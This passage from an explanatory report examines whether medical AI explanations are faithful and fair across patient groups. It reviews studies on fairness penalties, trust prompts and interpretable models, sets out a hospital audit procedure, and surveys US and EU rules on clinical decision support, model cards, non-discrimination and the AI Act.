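However, the comparison gave the new penalty an advantage. Özbulak and colleagues tried 5 settings of each output penalty alone but 25 settings of each combination with the new penalty, then picked the fairest result from each on the test data. The best of 25 noisy results will usually beat the best of 5, even if the extra penalty does nothing. Their main analysis fixed the cutoff for a positive diagnosis in advance and scored the whole trade-off between accuracy and fairness. It found gains of 1.5% to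 10.6%, all statistically significant, but it also compared 25 settings with 5. A better test would try the same number of settings for both and choose among them using patients outside the test data.

The method also works only on networks with a linear final layer, and it was tested on two yes-or-no diagnosis tasks without clinicians. The contributions are those of hidden features rather than image regions, so the training could leave a radiologist's heat map unchanged or make it worse.

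Feature contributions can be similar for two groups without faithfully explaining the model's predictions for either. If melanoma looks different in two groups, a good model should use different features for them, and a penalty that discourages this could hide a medically sensible difference. The penalty compares only patients with the same diagnosis, which removes the effect of differences in how common the disease is, but not of differences in how it appears.

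### Fairness constraints can reorder the reasons

Making a model fairer can also change the explanations clinicians are used to, and by different amounts for different groups. In *The Effect of Enforcing Fairness on Reshaping Explanations in Machine Learning Models*, Anderson and Visweswaran (2025) trained models with and without an equalized-odds constraint. They ranked the inputs by average SHAP score, separately for Black and non-Black people, and measured the correlation between the rankings with and without the constraint. A correlation of 1 means the order did not change.

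One dataset concerned urinary tract infections in young children, with seven inputs such as age, fever and earlier infections. For a random forest (a model that combines many decision trees), the correlation was 0.96 for Black children and 0.86 for other children. These are noticeable but modest changes in the order of the inputs. With seven inputs, 0.96 means that two neighbors in the list swapped places, and 0.86 is what would result if two inputs two places apart swapped.

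Anderson and Visweswaran misleadingly describe the second ranking as significantly different from the first. They tested whether the two rankings were correlated, and treated the lack of a significant correlation at the 1% level as proof of a difference. With only seven inputs, even a correlation of 0.86 is not significant at that level.

The largest change was in a neural network, with correlations of 0.57 for Black children and 0.75 for the others. But the constraint also cut the share of infections this network detected from 53% to about 1%, so its new ranking explains a model that no hospital would use. The network satisfies equalized odds because it misses nearly every infection in both groups. The other three models also lost 6 to 13 points of accuracy on this dataset.

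A faithful explanation has to change when the model does, so a changed ranking isn't a fault in the explanation. But an audit of the old model's explanations is of little use for judging the new one. Clinicians who have learned to expect fever at the top of the list may also think the software is broken when fever moves.

### Slowing clinicians down

Changes to the interface are meant to limit the harm from a bad explanation, not to improve the explanation. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2025) describes several "cognitive forcing" techniques, which interrupt a quick judgment so that the user has to think. The software can make clinicians enter their own diagnosis before it shows any advice, make them wait 30 seconds, or show several recommendations instead of one.

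The earlier experiments on medical AI are not encouraging. Among Xu and colleagues' participants, giving a diagnosis before seeing the advice did not significantly change final accuracy. In Spitzer and colleagues' study, radiologists who saw five possible diagnoses followed wrong advice far more often than those who saw one. Delays also take up working time. A radiologist who reads 100 scans a day would lose 50 minutes if each scan involved a 30-second delay, and Abulibdeh (2026), in *Who's really in the loop?*, argues that time pressure is already one reason why human oversight of medical AI often becomes superficial.

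Software could also show clinicians how uncertain an explanation is. For LIME, it could repeat the explanation 20 times and gray out any factor that keeps dropping off the list. Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025), in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, point to research on estimating the uncertainty of Shapley values. But a stable explanation may not be faithful to the model, and the uncertainty estimates may also be less accurate for some groups. If predictions labeled "90% certain" are right for 90% of men but 75% of women, the label will encourage clinicians to rely too much on the predictions for women.

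### Warning about poorly served groups

Balagopalan and colleagues recommend telling users about any remaining fidelity gaps. For instance, a screen could show that the explanation matched the model's prediction for 96% of patients overall but only 80% of patients like this one.

Such a warning could backfire if clinicians take it as a reason to distrust the prediction. By the rule derived earlier, when a model is wrong about 20% of patients, distrust helps only if the share of wrong advice that clinicians correct rises by more than four times as many percentage points as the share of right advice they accept falls. If the model is equally accurate for both groups, it may be safer to show only the prediction for the group that gets worse explanations, though this would also need testing.

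### Asking clinicians to judge the AI

In a small Japanese trial, Sakamoto, Harada and Shimizu tested whether a simple prompt would make physicians more critical (*Facilitating Trust Calibration in Artificial Intelligence–Driven Diagnostic Decision Support Systems*, 2024). They gave 20 physicians the same 20 written cases, each with an AI's list of ten possible diagnoses. The list included the right diagnosis in half of the cases. For each case, ten of the physicians also had to say whether they thought the right diagnosis was on the list.

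The physicians who answered this question got 41.5% of the diagnoses right, compared with 46% for the others, but the difference was not significant. The confidence interval runs from about 13 points worse with the prompt to 4 points better. The trial was therefore too small to show whether the prompt did harm, but the prompt is unlikely to produce the 15-point improvement that the researchers had planned for.

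The physicians' answers suggest why the prompt didn't help:

| | Said it was on the list | Said it was not |
|---|---|---|
| Right diagnosis on the list | 87 | 13 |
| Right diagnosis missing | 64 | 36 |

They trusted the list in 64 of the 100 judgments where it was wrong. Asking people whether they trust the AI gives them no new information to help them decide.

Physicians diagnosed 54.5% of cases correctly when they had judged the AI's list of diagnoses correctly, and 20.8% when they had not. Sakamoto and colleagues take this as a sign that better judgment of the AI could improve diagnosis. However, most of the correct judgments came from cases where the list contained the right diagnosis, which makes a case easier. The study did not adjust for whether the list contained the right diagnosis, so this may explain some or all of the link.

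The trial's report proposes that future trials tell physicians the AI's accuracy beforehand, warn them when they seem to trust it too much, and ask them more specific questions, such as which findings don't fit the AI's suggestion. The last idea seems the most promising for explanations, because it makes the clinician compare the listed reasons with the patient. Physicians in this trial weren't shown explanations, so it didn't test whether that would work.

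### The case for relying on validation

If explanations seldom help clinicians reject wrong advice, and are worse for some groups, hospitals might do better without them. Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, argue that current methods cannot reassure anyone about an individual decision, and that testing the model thoroughly is a more direct way to achieve safety. In Cinà and colleagues' summary of part of the argument, a clinician who sees an explanation for one patient often cannot tell whether it is sensible and falls back on intuition. Even an accurate explanation of how a model reached its answer does not show that the answer is right.

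Doctors already prescribe lithium because trials show that it works, although nobody fully understands how. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* includes the objection that AI models differ from drugs because a drug's effects usually carry over from the trial to other hospitals, but a model's accuracy may not. One model for detecting diabetic eye disease outperformed specialists during its development, but at a hospital in Thailand poor lighting made many of the photos unusable. This risk is real, but testing the model at the hospital would have revealed the lighting problem, and an explanation would not have fixed it.

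Cinà and colleagues call the choice between validation and explanation a false dichotomy, since a hospital can require both. They also argue that the criticism of explanations applies mainly to images, where a highlighted area doesn't show what the model recognized. A glucose value has a clear meaning, so a clinician can consider whether it should matter. The distinction is fair, but it can still be hard to judge whether a readable factor such as "age 84" should matter.

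Ghassemi and colleagues see a use for explanations of a model's behavior across many patients. According to *Trust and accuracy*, the Schwartz Reisman Institute's report on one of Ghassemi's talks, explanations should be used to audit and monitor systems for flaws and biases. An auditor can compare thousands of explanations, run several explanation methods and check the results against the model, none of which a doctor can do at the bedside.

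### The case for interpretable models

Another proposal is to use models that people can read directly, which need no separate explanation. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that a post-hoc explanation must be wrong somewhere, because one that matched the model perfectly could replace it. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong in a tenth of cases. Users don't know which cases those are, so Rudin concludes that they can trust neither the explanation nor the model.

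That conclusion is too strong, because doctors use many tests that are wrong more than a tenth of the time. But they usually know how often a test fails and for whom, which an average fidelity of 90% doesn't show.

Rudin also calls it a myth that interpretable models are necessarily less accurate. When the inputs are meaningful quantities, such as lab values, simple and complex models often perform about equally well. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, methods differed in performance by at most 1%, and the researchers gained more by reading the model to find and correct errors in the data. Cinà and colleagues cite a stroke-prediction model that matched the most accurate algorithms and was as easy to read as a conventional scoring chart.

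Part of the counterargument is that the best of all possible models is at least as accurate as the best readable model, because the readable models are among them. This is true, but it doesn't show how large the difference in accuracy is, and for lab values it may be close to zero. The difference is probably larger for scans, although Rudin argues that some forms of interpretability are possible there too.

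An interpretable model has no fidelity gap because it serves as its own explanation. It can still be less accurate for one group. For example, this happens with a logistic regression when the same value of a variable has opposite meanings in two groups. Clinicians also may not benefit from an interpretable model. The melanoma AI that Chanda and colleagues tested came close to Rudin's ideal because it based its diagnosis on the features it displayed, but the explanation did not significantly improve clinicians' accuracy.

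### The case for imperfect explanations

Hatherley and colleagues reply that an explanation doesn't have to replicate a model's reasoning to be useful. Scientists learn from simplified models they know are false. Human experts often give reasons that don't match how they reached a judgment, and other doctors rely on those reasons anyway. Hatherley and colleagues also cite an experiment by Senoner and colleagues in which radiologists found lung lesions 4.7 points more accurately with heat maps than with the AI's output alone.

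The experiment is evidence that heat maps can help, but explanations improved performance in fewer than half of the studies Jackson and colleagues counted. The comparison with human experts is less convincing, because a doctor can question a colleague's reasons and learn over the years when to discount them. Simplified models are useful in science because their users know where the models are unreliable, but a clinician doesn't know that LIME is unreliable for patients with normal potassium.

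With current displays, the evidence for most products seems to favor showing clinicians a well-tested prediction and leaving the explanations to auditors, unless a good trial shows that a particular product's display improves decisions. For lab values, developers should try an interpretable model first.

### How to audit explanations by group

Hospitals that do show explanations need to check them. *Artificial intelligence for pneumonia diagnosis*, a systematic review, notes that studies often display heat maps but less often measure their quality. The procedure below uses the measures described earlier and would suit a hospital that can run the model on its own records.

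1. Record exactly what clinicians see. If the screen shows three factors, test those three and not the full list. Note the version of the model, the settings of the explanation method and the reference patients.

2. Choose the groups and the smallest gap that would matter, then count the patients. Detecting a fall in fidelity from 95% to 90% takes about 430 patients per group, and detecting a fall from 95% to 93% takes about 2,200. For groups that are too small, report that the audit cannot tell.

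3. Check the model's accuracy in each group before measuring fidelity, because no explanation will repair a gap in accuracy.

4. Measure fidelity in each group with at least two methods, and repeat the measurement with randomly chosen factors as a baseline. For heat maps, also randomize the model's weights and confirm that the maps change.

5. Separate right predictions from wrong ones, and ill patients from healthy ones.

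6. Report the fidelity, group size and confidence interval for every group, including the largest. Use shuffled group labels to check whether chance could explain the gap.

7. If there is a gap, look for its cause before choosing a remedy. A list that is too short needs more lines, while a surrogate that fits badly may need different settings or a different method. Choose the version that is best for the worst-served group, and confirm the result on patients who played no part in the choice.

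8. Test the display on clinicians. An editorial, *Explainable artificial intelligence for trustworthy and human-centric healthcare*, recommends comparing their performance with and without explanations while keeping the AI's predictions the same. Count how often they correct wrong advice and accept right advice for patients in each group, and record how long they take.

9. Decide whether to show the explanation, show it with a warning or remove it. Repeat the audit whenever the developer retrains the model, even if the purpose of the retraining was to make it fairer.

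The first seven steps need only records, computing time and someone who can run the model. Step 8 is the most expensive, and a single hospital may have too few clinicians for it, so developers or groups of hospitals would probably have to share the work.

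## What regulators require of explanations and subgroup checks

The main US and EU rules on clinical AI do not require anyone to carry out such an audit or to report the fidelity of explanations for each patient group. No general rule in force requires clinical AI tools to provide explanations, either. In the United States, some software falls outside FDA regulation if clinicians can review the basis for its recommendations. The EU's AI Act will require developers to give hospitals information for interpreting a model's output, but lawmakers have postponed those duties to December 2027 and August 2028.

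### Software that the FDA does not regulate as a device

The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excludes some decision-support software from the legal definition of a medical device, so developers can sell it without FDA clearance. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) sets out how the agency interprets the law's four conditions. The software must meet all of them:

1. It does not analyze medical images, or signals such as a heart tracing.
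2. It displays or analyzes medical information, such as lab results or clinical guidelines.
3. It supports a health professional's decision and does not replace or direct their judgment.
4. It is meant to let the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

The FDA issued this version on January 29, 2026, and lists it as final. It makes a minor correction to a version from January 6, which replaced a 2022 interpretation. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) reports that the 2022 interpretation had drawn criticism. The four conditions are law, but the FDA's interpretation of them is not binding.

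The first condition rules out every tool that reads X-rays, mammograms or skin photos. The fourth rules out software for urgent decisions, because the FDA thinks clinicians making them are unlikely to have time to review the basis for the software's advice. It also considers them more prone to automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice even when other evidence shows it is wrong. A sepsis alarm is therefore a device even if it lists the reasons for an alert. The FDA does not intend to enforce device rules for software that predicts future heart disease from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test, but it does intend to enforce them for software that predicts a heart attack or similar event in the next 24 hours.

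The independent-review condition therefore applies mostly to lower-risk software. It doesn't oblige developers to explain their software's recommendations, because a developer that prefers to keep the basis for them secret can apply for clearance instead. The FDA doesn't always require an explanation for clearance either. It cleared Annalise Enterprise, which flags chest X-rays without showing where the finding is.

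### When the clinician reviews the wrong basis

To meet the fourth condition, the FDA recommends that developers name the inputs and describe in plain language how they built and tested the algorithm. Clinicians should be able to judge whether the data represent their patients, including by sex and ethnicity, and whether the software's performance is untested or highly variable in some groups. The screen should also show relevant facts about the individual patient, such as missing values.

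One of the FDA's examples is a hypothetical tool that suggests follow-up after a mammogram. Its developer trained it on 100,000 cases from 10 sites and describes its purpose, users and outputs. The FDA would still treat it as a device because the developer doesn't adequately disclose the inputs, gives no breakdown of the data by factors such as breast density and ethnicity, and provides nothing to help clinicians understand which variables most influenced a recommendation.

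The developer could try to fix the last problem by adding a SHAP list, but the FDA's recommendations do not include testing whether such a list matches the model. For example, the list might show breast density and family history for a woman whose recommendation actually depended on which clinic took the mammogram. Her doctor might confirm that both factors are accurate and accept the recommendation. The doctor would then be relying on the model without knowing it, having reviewed the list but not the basis for the recommendation. If this happens more often for Black women than for white women, doctors can independently review a smaller share of Black women's recommendations.

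It is unclear whether such software still qualifies for the exclusion. The law refers to what the software is intended to do, so a developer who sincerely believed the list was faithful might satisfy the wording. The FDA notes that some developers may need usability testing, but this would show whether clinicians understand the list, not whether it is faithful. Even a faithful list would not guarantee a critical review, since clinicians in experiments often missed a model's bias.

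Software that applies published guidelines meets the condition more convincingly. In another FDA example, a tool lists treatment options for kidney failure and shows how the patient's data match the criteria in the guidelines. The software actually uses these criteria, so the doctor can check the basis for the options it lists.

### The end of federal model cards

Separate rules cover the software hospitals use for patient records. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the US health department (HHS), certifies this software. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) explains that since January 2025, certified software that offers a predictive tool has had to make 31 facts about the tool available to users. HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) lists some of them, including the intended use, the training data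 and any use of specific demographic data. The California Attorney General's Office (2026) compared these "model cards" to nutrition labels.

The cards also cover the fairness of a tool's predictions, but not the quality of its explanations. They describe the model as a whole, so a clinician cannot use them to find out why one patient received a high score.

ONC's HTI-5 final rule, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), removes the requirement for the cards. Its main effective date is December 28, 2026, according to the GAO's report to Congress, *Department of Health and Human Services*, so the cards remain mandatory for a few more weeks. The rule also ends the requirement that developers manage the risks of their predictive tools, according to *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026).

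ONC argued that clinicians rarely opened the cards during care, that the cost of compliance discouraged investment, and that the safety of algorithms is a matter for the FDA and the federal nondiscrimination rule. Nonalgorithmic reports that a large majority of public comments opposed the removal. Some commenters pointed out that the cards' main readers were the hospital staff who buy tools and check their safety. This seems a good objection, because a hospital that wants to audit a tool by patient group needs to know what data the developer used. Hospitals can still demand this information in their contracts.

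Nonalgorithmic concludes that the nondiscrimination rule is the only federal minimum left for tools outside the FDA's device review. This is slightly overstated, since a developer that withholds information about its data and testing may no longer qualify for the exclusion from device regulation. But the FDA doesn't review excluded software before it goes on sale, so this condition is a weaker safeguard than a certification requirement.

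### The US rule against discrimination

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act bans discrimination based on race, color, national origin, sex, age or disability in health programs that receive federal money, including nearly every US hospital. A 2024 HHS rule applies the ban to "patient care decision support tools". Crowell & Moring's *HHS Applies Discrimination Prohibitions to Use of Automated and Non-Automated Patient Care* notes that the term covers triage flowcharts as well as software.

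The rule also requires hospitals to make reasonable efforts to identify tools whose inputs measure a protected characteristic, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from each one. This duty may not cover a model that receives zip code but not race, although the general ban on discrimination still applies.

A federal court in Mississippi struck down the 2024 rule's provisions on gender identity in October 2025, but HHS (2026) has confirmed that the other provisions remain in force. Enforcement may still be weak. Under an April 2025 executive order, federal agencies must give low priority to cases in which a neutral practice unintentionally disadvantages one group, and most fidelity gaps would fit that description.

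The rule does not mention explanations. A hospital that found its model's error rates equal for men and women could reasonably believe it had done enough.

### What the EU's AI Act will require

The AI Act places its main duties on "high-risk" systems. A medical AI tool is high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, that an outside body must assess before sale. Most diagnostic software falls into this category. Annex III also lists emergency patient triage as a high-risk use.

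Article 13 of the EU AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that hospitals and their staff can interpret the output and use it appropriately. The instructions must describe, where applicable, the system's ability to provide information that helps explain its output and, when appropriate, its performance for specific groups of people. But the Act doesn't require developers to report how good the explanations are for each group.

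Article 14 requires human oversight by people who can understand the system's limits, remain aware of automation bias, interpret its output correctly and override it. A developer that relied on heat maps to meet this requirement would have difficulty defending maps that misrepresented the model, especially if they did so mainly for one group. This makes the Act a stronger basis for demanding fidelity than the FDA's fourth condition, but this is an interpretation, because Article 14 contains no test of fidelity.

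None of these duties applies to clinical AI yet. They were due to apply from August 2026, or a year later for AI in medical devices, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. The law entered into force on July 27, 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*.

| Type of high-risk system | Duties apply from |
|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III, such as emergency triage | December 2, 2027 |
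| AI in products under EU safety law, such as medical devices | August 2, 2028 |

Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* describes a grace period for systems already on the market by these dates. In general, the Act will cover those systems only if their developers later change the design significantly, so some of today's tools could remain exempt for years.

The duties for medical devices could also shrink. SCL's *Council of the EU approves AI Omnibus reforms* reports that the European Commission will be able to limit the AI Act where the law on a type of product already contains similar requirements. In the meantime, the EU's medical device regulation requires evidence of safety and performance but has no specific provisions on AI explanations.

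One change in the Omnibus could make audits easier. EU data-protection law restricts the use of sensitive data such as ethnicity, which an auditor needs in order to compare ethnic groups. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the Omnibus extends the legal basis for using personal data to detect bias. A fidelity gap may not count as bias for this purpose, however, if the model's predictions are equally accurate for every group.

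### What patients can ask for

The information described so far is for clinicians and hospitals. None of the three US rules gives patients a right to an explanation. Article 86 of the AI Act does, but only for decisions based on AI systems with uses listed in Annex III, and only if the decision significantly affects the person in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. For example, a patient could ask for an explanation if a hospital gave them low priority with the help of a triage tool. Annex III does not list reading mammograms, so the right normally would not cover a patient whose mammogram the hospital checked with AI. The right depends on the Act's definition of high-risk systems, so patients probably cannot use it before December 2027.

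The patient is entitled to a clear and meaningful account of the AI's role in the decision and the decision's main elements. This account differs from the attribution on a clinician's screen. For a triage decision, the hospital might explain that the software rated the case as less urgent because the patient's pulse and oxygen level were normal, and that a nurse examined the patient and agreed.

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already gives patients a right to meaningful information about the logic of an automated decision, but mainly when the decision is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects. A clinician normally makes the final decision, so most clinical AI falls outside this right.

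Two rulings by the EU's Court of Justice could extend the reach of the GDPR's rules on automated decisions. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the court held that producing a score can be an automated decision if someone else relies heavily on it. Patients could argue the same about a hospital whose staff almost always follow the software. In a 2025 case about Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the court held that an explanation must cover the procedure and principles applied to the person's data, and that providing a complex formula is not enough.

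Of all these rules, the words "actually applied" come closest to a fidelity requirement. An explanation that cited fever when the model had used the patient's zip code would seem to fail it. But the right belongs to individuals, so it doesn't require anyone to compare explanations between groups. EU lawmakers may also change this right. Addleshaw Goddard (2026) reports that a separate proposal to amend the GDPR was still in the legislative process in July 2026.

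### A triage tool with unequal explanations

A hypothetical tool helps emergency nurses decide which patients need to see a doctor first. It uses age, sex, symptoms and vital signs, and lists three factors behind each rating. Its ratings are right for 85% of both men and women, but the lists are faithful for 95% of men and only 80% of women.

| Rule | Does it apply? | Would it reveal the fidelity gap? |
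|---|---|---|
| FDA's independent-review condition | No, because emergency triage is time-critical and the tool is a device | No |
| US model card | Until December 28, 2026, if the tool comes with certified record software | No, it covers predictions |
| Section 1557 | Yes, and sex is an input, so the hospital must try to reduce the risk of discrimination | Only if the hospital chooses to test explanations |
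| AI Act, Articles 13 and 14 | From December 2027 or August 2028 | Only if the developer or hospital tests explanations by group |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Probably from December 2027 | No, it covers one patient at a time |
| GDPR | Only if staff follow the tool almost automatically | No, it covers one patient at a time |

The two AI Act dates appear because the tool is a medical device and its use is also listed in Annex III, and it is not obvious which deadline applies to the developer's duties.

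A hospital and its supplier could follow all these rules in good faith without finding the gap, because the checks that compare groups focus on the tool's ratings, which are equally accurate for men and women.

The gap could also affect the explanations that patients have a right to receive. If 1,000 men and 1,000 women asked why they had to wait, and the hospital based its answers on the lists, about 50 men and 200 women would receive a wrong account of how the tool had rated them and could not tell from the answer alone that it was wrong.

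A woman who received worse care could complain under Section 1557, but she would probably need evidence that the poor explanations had led nurses to make more mistakes about women. The 15-point gap would not prove this, because nurses might correct wrong ratings equally often whatever the list showed. Only the hospital and the developer are likely to have the records needed to find out. A hospital can make fidelity results for each group a condition of buying the tool, so that it learns of any gap before a patient is harmed.
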